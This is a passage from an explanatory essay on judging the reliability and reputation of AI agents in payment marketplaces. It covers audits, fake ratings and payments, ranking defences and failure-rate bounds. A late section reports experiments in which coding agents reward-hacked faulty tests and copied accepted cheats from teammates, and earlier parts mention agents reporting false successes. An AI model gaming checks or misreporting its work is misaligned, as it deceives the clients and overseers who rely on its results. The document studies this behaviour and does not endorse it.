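It also uses an average, which can hide differences between kinds of failure. Suppose the 24 failures were 4 missed payments and 20 expenses in the wrong category. Clients notice all 4 missed payments because suppliers chase them, but they notice only 2 of the 20 wrong categories, so there are 6 disputes. Clients still notice one failure in four overall, but missed payments make up two thirds of the disputes and only a sixth of the failures. A firm that relied on the disputes would wrongly conclude that missed payments are the most common failure.

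Scores based on dispute rates can also rank agents in the wrong order, because careful clients notice more of an agent's failures. A rival agent with 12 disputes in 1,200 jobs looks twice as bad as the invoice agent. But if the rival's clients are accountants who notice three out of four failures, it had an estimated 12/0.75 = 16 failures, compared with 24 for the invoice agent.

The formula doesn't help with severe failures, because none has appeared in the record and zero divided by any d is zero. Working out how many severe failures a clean record could have missed requires error bounds.

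### The cost of better checks

Escrow with an independent evaluator makes bad work more likely to be noticed. This makes sense for large jobs, but many payments to agents are tiny. Ramji and colleagues collected data on 66 million x402 payments from 157 days in 2026, worth $6.1 million in total. The median payment was one cent, while evaluators may set a minimum price, such as $1. Checking every payment at that price would have cost $66 million, nearly 11 times the value of the payments.

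But an error can cost far more than the agent's fee, so a firm might still pay for an evaluator on every invoice above, say, $10,000. The evaluator also has to be more reliable than the client. A cheap AI judge may make the errors described above, and a human evaluator could collude with the operator. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) suggests assigning evaluators at random and tracking how reliable each one is.

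Random audits take less time because auditors check only a sample, which must include jobs that nobody complained about. If a proper check of an invoice takes ten minutes, checking all 1,200 would take 200 hours, and checking 100 would take about 17. But if the agent had 24 failures, a sample of 100 would contain only two on average, and about one time in eight it would contain none. To measure how often clients notice failures, auditors would compare the failures they found with the disputes clients had raised. With so few failures in each agent's sample, the marketplace would have to pool results from many agents.

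Small payments make it harder to check the work. Auditing one in every thousand x402 payments, at $1 per audit, would have cost about $66,000, or 1% of the payments' total value. But the payments went to 50,390 providers, so each provider would have had little more than one audit on average. That is enough to estimate a failure rate for the whole market but not for a single agent.

Auditors can find more failures by choosing suspicious jobs. Advani trained a simple program to recognise false successes from the wording and found that reviewing the 10% of jobs it rated most suspicious would catch 72% of the false successes, compared with 10% for a random sample of the same size. The paper gives 13% for the best AI judge, but the comparison is unfair. The judge's figures imply that nearly half of its test cases were false successes, so flagging a tenth of the cases could have caught at most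 about a fifth of them. Half of the jobs the simple program flagged were fine, and it did much worse when trained on airline tasks and tested on retail tasks, or the reverse. A marketplace would still need random audits to estimate the overall failure rate, because the suspicious jobs are not typical.

None of these checks will catch a leak that surfaces months later. A marketplace can account for such leaks by delaying the score or revising it when new facts emerge. Chishti and colleagues propose a record for each job that lists the kind of check used, the strength of that kind of check, and any later dispute or reversal. A job that passed an expert's review could then count for more than one that passed an automatic scan. The proposal is a design, not a working system, and it doesn't settle how to measure the strength of a check.

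If the invoice agent did 200 jobs a month and the marketplace waited 90 days before counting each one, half of its 1,200 jobs would not count yet, and a newcomer would have no score for its first three months. The marketplace could pay operators at once and delay only the score, but it would then have no payment to withhold if it later discovered a failure. Chishti and colleagues propose that operators put down a deposit that they lose if the work turns out to be bad. To cover a leak discovered after six months, the marketplace would have to hold the deposit for at least that long, which small operators may not be able to afford.

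## How much of the record is real, and what does it cost to fake?

We have assumed so far that all of the invoice agent's 1,200 jobs came from real clients, but its operator could have invented some of them. In a Sybil attack, one person creates many false identities and uses them to pose as independent clients or reviewers. This is easy on a public ledger, where anyone can open any number of accounts without giving a name.

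The attack works on both ratings and payments. To fake ratings, an operator opens accounts and uses them to praise its own agent or criticise a rival. To fake payments, the operator funds fake client accounts and uses them to hire and pay its agent. The money returns to the operator, who can reuse it, so the only cost is any fee the network or marketplace charges per payment. Escrow doesn't prevent this, because under ERC-8183 the fake client can also be the evaluator and accept the work.

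To raise the invoice agent's beta score from 0.994 to 0.999, the operator would need 5,798 more good jobs. Xiong and colleagues found that submitting a rating on Base, a low-cost blockchain linked to Ethereum, costs a median of $0.0027, so 5,798 false ratings would cost about $16. Faking jobs is more expensive on a marketplace that takes a commission. If the agent charged $2 per invoice and the marketplace kept 5%, the same number of false jobs would cost about $580.

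### Ratings without jobs

Xiong and colleagues collected every identity and feedback record in the ERC-8004 registries on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base, from their launch in early 2026 to 13 May. They found 173,473 registered agents and about 155,300 feedback records. They then opened the files linked to the feedback and looked for proof of payment or a reference to a task.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
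|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Records with no payment proof or task link | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no feedback without it | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

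A missing proof doesn't make a rating false, because honest clients may not bother with one. So the team also checked whether the reviewers on Base had ever sent anyone the kind of transfer that x402 uses. Only 6.2% had, and they wrote 5.1% of the feedback. This check would miss clients who paid another way or used a free service, but many of the rated agents don't seem to offer any service. Of the 28,592 agents with ratings on Base, 11,800 had no link to a registration file, and only 4,495 had a valid file that listed a service.

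The few proofs of payment are hard to interpret. On Base, 770 records had one, and 92.6% of these came from flagged reviewers, the same share as for records with no evidence. Xiong and colleagues conclude that a proof means little, since nobody verifies it and a reviewer can write anything in the field. However, 669 of the 770 proofs contain a code that leads to an actual payment on the ledger, and all but one of these payments went into the escrow account of a single platform, the Agent Commerce Protocol. Operators may have been paying themselves through the escrow, or the method for flagging reviewers may have caught ordinary users of the platform.

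### How one rating can move an average

The ERC-8004 registry can return the plain average of an agent's ratings. This average is very easy to manipulate because the registry accepts almost any number between -10^38 and 10^38 as a rating.

Suppose an agent has n ratings with an average of m, so that they add up to nm. One more rating, with value v, changes the average to (nm + v)/(n + 1). If an attacker wants the new average to be t, the required rating is

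v = (n + 1)t − nm

If clients rate the invoice agent's good jobs 100 and its disputed jobs 0, its 1,200 ratings average 99.5. A rival could reduce that average to 50 with a single rating of 1,201 × 50 − 1,200 × 99.5 = −59,350. The registry would accept the rating, and submitting it on Base would cost a fraction of a cent. A longer record offers no protection, because the attacker can submit a larger negative number. The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero.

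An obvious remedy is to limit ratings to between 0 and 100, so that an attacker needs more of them. Adding k ratings of 0 to n ratings that average m reduces the average to nm/(n + k), so an attacker needs at least n(m − t)/t ratings to reduce it to t. Pulling the invoice agent down to 90 would take 127 ratings, costing 34 cents in total. Raising an average to t takes at least n(t − m)/(100 − t) ratings of 100. An agent with ten ratings averaging 60 would need 30 perfect ratings to reach 90.

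Most agents in the registries have even shorter records, averaging two to seven ratings depending on the network. Xiong and colleagues calculated that, even with a cap of 100, the median agent needs only one perfect rating to reach 90, and 68% to 88% of agents need five or fewer.

A marketplace could also use the median, which is the middle rating when they are sorted. One extreme rating hardly affects it, so an attacker has to outnumber the honest clients. The median gives much better protection than the average, but the 1,189 ratings of 0 needed to bring the invoice agent's median down from 100 to 0 would cost only about $3.21 on Base. The median also hides complaints when ratings are simply good or bad. The invoice agent's median would be 100 whether it had 6 disputes or 500.

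Xiong and colleagues recommend a median or a trimmed average, along with a limit on how much each reviewer can count. One reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times. A reviewer could get around a per-account limit by opening more accounts, so for the limit to work, the marketplace has to identify which accounts belong to the same person.

### Accounts with the same funder

A new blockchain account usually needs a little of the network's own currency to pay fees, and somebody has to send it. Xiong and colleagues traced the first such payment to each reviewer and linked reviewers whose money came from the same source. The shares of flagged reviewers in the table are based on these links.

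Some groups of reviewers behaved in ways that are hard to explain innocently. On BSC, 20 accounts with the same funder wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, nearly three quarters of all feedback on that network, and 73% of their scores were exactly 70. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts through a contract. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the accounts then did nothing more.

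Only some of this looks like an attempt to inflate scores. The team recalculated the scores of agents that had both flagged and unflagged ratings. Removing the flagged ones lowered the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum, but raised it by 9 points on BSC and hardly changed it on Base. This suggests that coordinated reviewers were praising agents on Ethereum, while much of the activity on the other two networks may be automated filler. Attackers also had little money to gain. Among agents on Base whose payments the team could trace, the median had received 70 cents in total, which is 259 times the cost of a false rating but hardly worth an attacker's time. The team left out payments through escrow or to shared accounts, so the true amounts are probably higher.

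A shared funder also doesn't prove that one person controls the accounts. A cryptocurrency exchange can send many customers' withdrawals from the same account. Xiong and colleagues exclude smart contracts (programs on the blockchain) as funders but don't mention excluding exchanges, so some flagged reviewers may be strangers who use the same exchange. This makes the shares for Ethereum and Base less certain than the share for BSC, where one repetitive group wrote most of the feedback.

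### Payments that come back

Xiong and colleagues also recommend that the registry accept feedback only with evidence of a real interaction, such as an x402 payment. This would help only if payments were harder to fake than ratings. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) counted 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026. Most of these payments seem to have stayed within groups of linked accounts.

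The usual signs of fake trading (bots, regular timing and identical amounts) are of little use here, because real agents are also bots and may pay the same tenth of a cent for every call to a service. So the team used a four-step test to check whether the money ever reached anyone outside the payer's own group.

1. Find each payment and identify the account that authorised it, as opposed to the facilitator that submitted it.
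2. Trace where the payer's money came from and where the recipient sent it.
3. Group accounts into a cluster if they share a funder that deals almost only with that group, or if their addresses have an unlikely pattern in common. Exchanges and other accounts that deal with everyone can't link accounts into a cluster.
4. Check whether the recipient is in the payer's cluster and, if so, whether any money leaves the cluster.

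| Category | Meaning | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | The payer pays itself, or no money ever leaves the cluster | 21.20% | 54.08% |
| Internal | The payer and recipient are in one cluster, but some money leaves it | 63.78% | 16.82% |
| Unattributed | The recipient is outside the payer's cluster, or the payer has no known cluster | 15.02% | 29.09% |

Most of the fictitious payments came from three accounts that paid themselves 27.1 million times in November 2025, then all stopped within two seconds of each other. The team applied the "fictitious" label very strictly. In the cluster around a service called lnpay, 337 accounts, each funded with $40 or $50, made 31.6 million payments to one recipient, which took in $415,765 and returned $408,848 to the original funder. The team classified these payments as internal rather than fictitious because the remaining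 $6,917 went elsewhere.

Faking x402 payments has been cheap because the facilitator usually pays the blockchain fee. Ling and colleagues estimate that the fees for all 136.7 million payments came to about $355,583, or a quarter of a cent each, and another of their methods gives less than half that. At the higher estimate, an operator could match the invoice agent's 1,200 jobs by paying itself 1,200 times, and the facilitator would pay the fees of about $3. Coinbase, the largest facilitator, began charging for each payment on 1 January 2026, and the number of payments collapsed that day. Some of the large clusters were also winding down that month, so the team can't say how much of the fall the charge caused.

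Operators have a reason to inflate their payment counts, since public sites rank services by them. Raw totals also attract press coverage. *Coinbase’s x402 Records 138.5M Transactions* (Ishtiaque, 2026) presented a count by the analysis firm Chainalysis as a sign of rapid growth in payments by AI agents. TRM Labs, another analysis firm, counted 198.9 million payments worth $52.7 million on Base, Solana and Polygon, but then asked how much of that activity was real commerce.

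### Fraud, or a company that holds its customers' money?

Internal payments can look fake even when they are for jobs that real customers wanted. Suppose a company runs agents for 1,000 customers, who pay it by card. The company funds all the agents from a single account, and the agents then buy services for the customers. On the ledger this looks like one funder with 1,000 false clients. If the agents buy a service that the company itself sells, the money also returns to the account it came from.

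Ling and colleagues therefore say only that the internal payments can't be counted as payments between independent parties, not that they are fake. They also checked how much of their result depends on shared funding alone. Each of the three largest clusters has at least one further sign of coordination, such as money returning to the funder, or 70% of the payers making their first payment on the same day. If all the clusters without a second sign were uncoordinated, the combined share of fictitious and internal payments would fall from 85% to 72%. But a company that sells its service to its own customers could also show some of these second signs, so even the 72% may include real jobs.

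Timing is another clue, because people sleep and payments that depend on human demand should rise and fall over the day. The team measured this daily rhythm for payers with at least 50 payments, on a scale where 0 means activity is the same at all hours. The median was 0.79 for payers of independently advertised services, 0.12 for payers in the internal clusters and 0.08 for the fictitious ones. Most of the clusters therefore look like scripts running around the clock. However, a minority of the payers in them had a strong daily rhythm, and some real agents work at night.

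Given these doubts, the amount of genuine trade could be anywhere from $187,861 to $20.3 million. The rest of the $44.1 million was fictitious, and only $187,861 demonstrably went from payers outside a service's cluster to a service in Coinbase's public catalogue.

A client who reads an agent's record on the ledger may have no way to tell 1,000 customers of one company from one operator with 1,000 accounts. Xiong and colleagues suggest limiting the influence of each funder or cluster. This would stop the operator, but it would also treat the company's 1,000 customers as roughly one client. The company could vouch that its customers are real, but clients would then have to trust the company.

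### Weighting payments by who pays

Another approach leaves false accounts in place but gives their payments very little weight. *Sybil-Resistant Service Discovery for Agent Economies* (Shi and Joo, 2025) proposes TraceRank, a ranking that treats each payment as an endorsement and weights it by the payer's reputation.

Their example has two services. One promises free tokens and attracts 10,000 new accounts that pay $1 each. The other runs background checks for 50 experienced traders, who pay $5,000 between them. The first service wins on both the number of payments and their total value. TraceRank gives each account a starting score based on outside information, such as its trading record or social media presence, and an account with no such information starts at zero. It then calculates

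score = starting score + α × weighted average of the payers' scores

where α is a number between 0 and 1, and larger and more recent payments get more weight. Payers can receive payments too, so their scores depend on other accounts, and the calculation repeats until the scores settle. If the 10,000 new accounts all have a score of zero, they add nothing to the first service, however many of them there are.

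Because the formula uses an average, an attacker could also fake a high score or lower a competitor's. Suppose α is 0.8, the 50 traders each have a score of 1 and paid $100, and the background-check service has no starting score. The service's score would be 0.8. A fake service paid once, by a single trader with a score of 1, would also get 0.8, so an attacker would need to buy or hack only one reputable account. A rival could lower the real service's score by paying it from new accounts. If 333 new accounts each paid it $1, they would make up half the weight in the average, and its score would fall to 0.4.

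The starting scores also need protection. Shi and Joo suggest that these scores could include attestations from the ERC-8004 registries, which would let cheap false ratings affect them again. They leave testing to future work, so there is no evidence yet of how well TraceRank ranks real services.

### Making false reputation cost real money

Anduin, designed by Ramji and colleagues at the stablecoin company Circle, uses only past payments and doesn't need starting scores. They argue that voluntary ratings are too rare to rely on, citing a total of fewer than 4,000 from Xiong and colleagues. But that study counted about 155,300. A better reason to avoid ratings is that a large share of them are suspicious.

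Anduin scores a provider separately for each buyer, starting from the providers that the buyer has already paid. It then finds other buyers who have paid those providers, and the other providers those buyers have paid. Each payment acts like a pipe whose width is the amount paid, and a provider's score is the most that can flow from the buyer to that provider.

Suppose a firm has paid $4 to a currency-rate service and now needs an agent to process invoices. Two other firms have used both the service and the agent. Firm A paid $8 to each, and Firm B paid $1 to each. Ramji and colleagues use these amounts to compare three versions of the score.

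- Basic flow: everything has to pass through the firm's own $4 payment, so the invoice agent scores 4.
- Summed flow: Firm A and Firm B each get their own copy of the $4 pipe. Firm A's route can carry $4, and Firm B's can carry $1, so the score is 5.
- Amplified flow: the two copies form one shared pipe that can carry $8. Firm A could pass on $8 and Firm B $1, but the shared pipe supplies only $8, so the score is 8.

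The basic version never gives a provider more credit than the buyer has spent, which limits manipulation but produces many ties. The other two versions give a provider more credit when several buyers have chosen it.

Ramji and colleagues prove a limit that holds for all three. If an attacker pays m dollars to providers it doesn't control, its fake provider can't score more than m, no matter how many false buyers it creates. Every route to the fake provider passes through a false buyer that has paid a provider the real buyer already uses, and the flow through the false buyers can't exceed what they paid those providers. The attacker can add any amount of capacity to the last link in the route by paying itself, but this doesn't raise the limit.

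To beat the invoice agent's amplified score of 8, an attacker would have to pay the currency-rate service a little over $8. A simpler rating might count how many other buyers have used both a known provider and the new one. The invoice agent has two such buyers, so the attacker would need three fake buyers, each making one payment to each provider. At the average fee of $0.017 that the team uses, this would cost about 10 cents.

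### How well Anduin works

The team tested Anduin on 90 days of x402 payments, up to 21 June 2026. The test covered the 813 buyers (0.6% of all buyers in the data) who, in the following 30 days, paid an established provider that was new to them. In the main comparison, Anduin's best setting ranked the new provider first for 23.6% of these buyers, compared with 3.7% for a ranking by number of payments received. Taking first place with all 813 buyers would cost an attacker $8,259, or 20% of what those buyers had spent, compared with $358 if the ranking counted shared buyers.

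These two comparisons use different rivals and settings. The table shows all of Anduin's versions under the setting the team used to measure attack costs, which weights each payment by its value plus the fee.

| Ranking | Next provider ranked first | Cost of first place | Cost of a top-ten place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of payments received | 3.7% | $217,539 | $848 |
| Number of shared buyers | 23.2% | $358 | $100 |
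| Anduin, basic flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $1,701 |
| Anduin, summed flow | 20.0% | $4,330 | $961 |
| Anduin, amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $1,145 |

Counting shared buyers predicts purchases about as well as Anduin, but Anduin costs 23 times as much to manipulate. Counting payments looks very secure if an attacker wants first place, because the attacker would have to overtake the busiest provider, but reaching the top ten costs less than it does with Anduin. Anduin's predictions were most accurate, at 25.5%, when it weighted each buyer's link to a provider by how many separate days the buyer had paid it. The team didn't price attacks on that version, because attackers would have to spend time as well as money.

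The 20% is also an average over a whole market. An attacker could take first place with the largest buyer, who had spent $12,612, for $291, or 2.3% of that spending. If the ranking counted shared buyers, it would cost only $1.86.

Ling and colleagues' results raise a further doubt about Anduin's predictions. Ramji and colleagues removed payments from an account to itself, but they don't describe removing payments within linked clusters, which made up nearly two thirds of the payments on Base. If an operator has 100 false clients paying one of its services and moves them to a new service a few at a time, Anduin could correctly predict where the rest will go once the first few have moved. Some of its successes may therefore come from predicting a script. The huge self-payment campaign ended before Anduin's data begin in March 2026, so the problem may be smaller in this period. Repeating the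 test without the linked clusters would show how much they affect the results.

Even a real purchase is weak evidence that the buyer was satisfied. In 51% of the buyer–provider pairs in Anduin's data, the buyer had paid only once. Some of those buyers may have needed only one job done, and others may have been too unhappy with the work to come back. Anduin counts both as support for the provider, so the invoice agent's six disputed jobs would raise its score if the clients had paid in advance.

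### Where the proof doesn't apply

The proof assumes the attacker owns none of the providers the buyer already uses. If the attacker owned the currency-rate service in the example, it would get back the $8 its false clients paid, and the attack would cost only the fees. An operator could first sell something cheap and popular, then use it to promote a worse agent to the same buyers.

It also assumes that no honest buyer has ever paid the fake provider. Ramji and colleagues reason that such a payment would reflect real service, not manipulation. But the limit of m dollars would not apply to an operator who serves honest buyers well at first and cheats them later, because that operator's score would come from real buyers.

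The attacker also doesn't necessarily lose the money it pays to outside providers, because it gets their services in return. An operator that already spends $500 a month on data could buy that data through its false clients. Its score would still be within the limit, but the attack would cost almost nothing extra.

Most importantly for the invoice agent, Anduin compares the cost of an attack with what buyers pay for services, not with what they could lose. Spending $291 to win over one large buyer isn't worthwhile for a few small fees, but it is if the agent can then send a $10,000 invoice payment to the wrong account. A global reputation score also doesn't limit how much a buyer might risk. *AgentValve* (2026) sets a limit based on how much trust honest agents have extended to the recipient's part of the network, and creating more false identities there doesn't raise it. To protect a firm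 that hires the invoice agent, a limit like this would have to cover the invoices the agent pays as well as its fee.

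## How much reliability does a clean record demonstrate?

Suppose all 1,200 of the invoice agent's jobs were real, and an auditor checked every one and found no severe failure. This removes any doubt about false clients and unnoticed mistakes. But the agent may still have a severe failure in its next 1,200 jobs, and a firm that hires it needs to know how likely that is.

### The rule of three

An agent that fails severely in a share p of its jobs has a probability of 1 − p of completing one job safely, and (1 − p)^n of completing n independent jobs safely. For 1,200 jobs, this gives the following figures.

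| True rate of severe failures | Chance of 1,200 clean jobs |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 89% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 55% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 30% |
| 1 in 400 | 5% |
| 1 in 100 | less than 0.001% |

The clean record practically rules out a rate of 1 in 100, but an agent that fails once in 2,000 jobs would have a record like this more often than not. By convention, statisticians reject any rate that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. To find the cut-off, they solve

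(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, which works well for records of more than about 30 jobs. For the invoice agent, the rule gives 3/1,200, which is 0.25%, or one severe failure in 400 jobs.

One in 400 is an upper bound, and the true rate could be far lower. The 95% means that an agent with a rate of 1 in 400 or worse would have at most a 5% chance of such a clean record. The probability that the invoice agent is better than 1 in 400 may not be 95%, because it also depends on how common bad agents are.

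A single severe failure would raise the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, or roughly 1 in 250 for the invoice agent. The agent would then need about 700 more clean jobs to bring the bound back to 1 in 400.

### What one failure would cost

Suppose the agent charges $2 per invoice, a clerk would cost the firm $10 per invoice, and a severe failure costs $10,000, or 5,000 times the fee. The agent saves the firm $8 per invoice. At the upper bound, the expected loss from severe failures is

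1/400 × $10,000 = $25 per invoice

so the agent could cost the firm three times what it saves. Over another 1,200 invoices, the firm would save $9,600 and lose an average of $30,000 to three severe failures.

The agent is worth hiring if its failure rate is below $8/$10,000, or 1 in 1,250. By the rule of three, demonstrating this takes 3 × 1,250 = 3,750 clean jobs. More generally, the number of clean jobs needed is

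3 × cost of a severe failure / saving per job

If a severe failure cost $100,000, the agent would need 37,500 clean jobs. At 200 jobs a month, that would take more than 15 years.

Clerks also fall for fraud, so the firm should count the losses they cause too. If clerks paid a fraudster once in 5,000 invoices, a clerk would cost $12 per invoice, including those losses. The agent would then need only 3,000 clean jobs to show that it was worth hiring, but 15,000 to show that it was as safe as the clerks.

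### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Engineers faced the same problem decades ago with software that controls aircraft. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails about once in ten billion hours. Waiting for one failure would take more than a million years with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once, and one failure is too few to estimate a rate.

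Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, looked at the problem as one of prediction. They showed that an observer who starts out knowing nothing about a program, and then watches it run for some time without failing, should give it only even odds of running for that long again. For jobs, the chance that the next m are clean after n clean ones is

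n/(n + m)

The invoice agent therefore has a 75% chance of completing its next 400 jobs without a severe failure, a 50% chance for 1,200 jobs, and a 9% chance for 12,000. An observer who already had good reason to expect a reliable agent would give better odds, but mostly because of those earlier reasons rather than the record.

Fixing faults as they appear improves reliability less and less, because a program's worst faults tend to show up early and those that remain rarely cause failures. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, nearly 12 times as much testing increased the estimated time between failures less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

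The same arithmetic applies to driverless cars. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock start from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles without a death by 2015. By the same rule, that record couldn't rule out a death rate about 200 times that of human drivers.

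More common failures are much easier to measure. With human drivers, reported injuries occur 77 times per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to demonstrate a rate at least as low.

Kalra and Paddock also calculated how much evidence it takes to estimate a failure rate, rather than just put an upper limit on it. To get within 20% of the true rate, a tester has to observe about 96 failures. For road deaths, that would take 8.8 billion miles. The invoice agent has only 6 disputes, so its true dispute rate could be from about 0.2% to 1.1%. Reaching 96 disputes at the present rate would take 19,200 jobs.

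An invoice agent doesn't need to be as reliable as an aircraft, and it can build up a record faster than a car can. The table shows how long a clean record has to be to support various claims about reliability.

| Claim about severe failures | Clean jobs needed | Time at 200 jobs a month |
|---|---|---|
| No more than 1 in 400 | 1,200 | 6 months |
| No more than 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 15 months |
| No more than 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 12.5 years |
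| No more than 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 125 years |

Running 1,000 copies of the agent would shorten the 125 years to six weeks. Butler and Finelli allow for a similar shortcut when a system receives few inputs and testers can run it much faster than real time. But they warn that such systems usually take longer to handle each input, and that someone still has to check the answers.

The firm could also limit how much it loses when the agent fails. If it required a person to approve invoices over $1,000, its expected loss at the upper bound would fall from $25 to $2.50 per invoice, well below the $8 it saves. Littlewood and Strigini describe a similar approach in the British nuclear industry, whose guidelines never relied on safety-critical software failing less than once in 10,000 demands. Plants also had to have separate safety mechanisms.

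### Jobs that succeed or fail together

The rule of three assumes that jobs are independent, like coin tosses, but many of an invoice agent's jobs are nearly identical. Suppose the 1,200 invoices came from 200 suppliers, each with its own fixed layout. If the agent fails only when it misreads a layout, each supplier's invoices after the first add almost no evidence. The record then contains only 200 separate trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/200, or 1.5%, instead of 0.25%.

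Running 1,000 copies for six weeks has the same weakness. All the copies would work through the same period, which might not include the end of a tax year or a change in a bank's payment format. If such an event caused one copy to fail, it would probably cause many others to fail on the same day. The 300,000 clean jobs would be good evidence about everyday invoices but almost no evidence about rare events that affect every copy. Many copies can build up an excellent record before such a failure. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of the Bell telephone switches in the US, which reportedly met their target of no more than three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

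Agents with different names and operators may also run on the same AI model. A firm might hire a second agent to check the first one's payments. If each agent misses a fraudulent invoice in one job out of 400, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same invoice in only one job out of 160,000 (400 × 400). If they share a model and always make the same mistakes, that rises to one job out of 400, and the second agent adds no protection.

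Even agents with separately developed models would probably share some mistakes, because some invoices are harder than others. Suppose that 1% of invoices are convincing forgeries, that each agent misses a quarter of these, and that neither makes mistakes on the rest. Each agent still fails once in 400 jobs. But both fail on the same job 1% × 1/4 × 1/4 of the time, or once in 1,600 jobs, which is 100 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

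In an experiment described by Butler and Finelli, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of the same program on a million inputs each. The versions failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, but they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A later review, *Modelling software design diversity* by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, found clear evidence that using several different versions improves reliability to some degree. A firm can therefore expect some benefit from adding a second agent that runs on a different model, but it can't multiply the two agents' failure rates to estimate how often both will fail.

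A shared model also makes other agents' records relevant. If three other invoice agents on the same model had each paid a fraudster, a firm should worry about this one too, even though its own record is clean. Those failures would be weaker evidence than a failure of its own, because the other agents may have different tools and instructions.

### A different mix of work

The bound of 1 in 400 applies only to future work that resembles past work. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program's reliability depends on its environment. The same operating system can be dependable at one site and crash often at another. When they wrote, nobody knew how to measure the differences between environments well enough to predict a program's reliability in one from its results in another.

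The upper bound for the invoice agent's 1,140 domestic invoices alone is still close to 1 in 400. For its 60 foreign-currency invoices, the upper bound is 3/60, or 1 in 20.

A marketplace could report separate bounds like these only if it knew which differences mattered. Besides currency, they might include the size of the payment, the language of the invoice, or whether the supplier has recently changed banks. Some may not appear in the log. The number of forged invoices could also rise even if the same kinds of firm kept hiring the agent.

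### The same agent in a team

Seeing what other agents do can also change an agent's behaviour a great deal. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on agents that cheat to pass an automatic check. The agents received programming problems that each had one faulty test, which every correct program failed. The instructions prohibited tricks to get past the tests and required agents to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the problem, while a cheating agent might write code that returned the answer the faulty test expected.

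When agents worked alone, 7% of them cheated. Vaid then put agents running on the same model into teams. Each team had a file that showed its members' code from the previous round, with any code that had passed the tests labeled "accepted". When the file contained an accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work. A marketplace that had watched these agents only when they worked alone would have underestimated their cheating rate in teams with an accepted cheat in the file by a factor of about 13.

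Much smaller changes also had an effect. When agents working alone were told in one extra sentence that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. Many clients would include a sentence like this in a job description simply to explain how they approve work.

Rejecting the cheats didn't fully solve the problem. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Vaid suggests that an "accepted" label acts as permission. Agents may also have cheated because the file showed them a method that worked when every honest attempt had failed, which would explain why many copied even rejected cheats. Warnings from honest teammates worked better. In teams with one cheat in the file and no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning, and 2 after two.

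The effect faded when agents could no longer see the cheat. When agents went on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. This is some reason to start each job in a new conversation, so that a bad example from one client's work doesn't affect the next client's.

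The effect of an accepted cheat also differed between models. With GPT-4.1, one accepted cheat raised the share of agents that cheated from 9% to 86%. With GPT-5.6 Terra, a newer OpenAI model, the share rose less, from 17% to 58%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which an accepted cheat was in view. By the rule of three, 84 clean cases give an upper bound of 3.6% on its cheating rate. But Vaid usually reached 84 by running 14 problems six times each. If a model's behaviour depends mainly on the problem, there were only 14 separate trials, and the bound is about 19%.

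These experiments don't show how much an invoice agent's behaviour would change in a team. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and about four fifths of the 20,111 agents used the same model. Cheating on a test is also much less serious than paying a fraudster. But the invoice agent could face a similar temptation if it joined a group of agents whose shared log showed that another agent had got mismatched invoices approved by editing the orders. Its 1,200 jobs for separate clients would give no information about whether it would do the same.

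### Missing jobs and missing agents

The calculations so far assume that the agent takes every job it is offered. But on many marketplaces, operators can choose which jobs to bid for, and the invoice agent can set difficult invoices aside for a person. If it set aside 200 of its 1,200 invoices, it made payment decisions on only 1,000, and the upper bound for those is 0.3%.

Refusing hard jobs can hide a serious weakness. Suppose that one invoice in ten is hard, and that an agent fails severely on one hard invoice in 50 but never on an easy one. If it accepted every invoice, it would fail severely once in 500 jobs on average and would have only a 9% chance of completing 1,200 without a severe failure. If it accepted only easy invoices, its record would always be clean. The next client would be safe if the agent kept refusing hard invoices, but at risk if they required it to handle everything.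 A marketplace could show whether an agent has been selective by publishing the jobs it refused or passed to a person, along with those it completed.

Clients also choose which jobs to give an agent. A cautious firm may give a new agent only small, simple invoices and have a clerk check the results before it pays them. A record from such jobs is weak evidence of how reliably the agent would handle large payments without a clerk.

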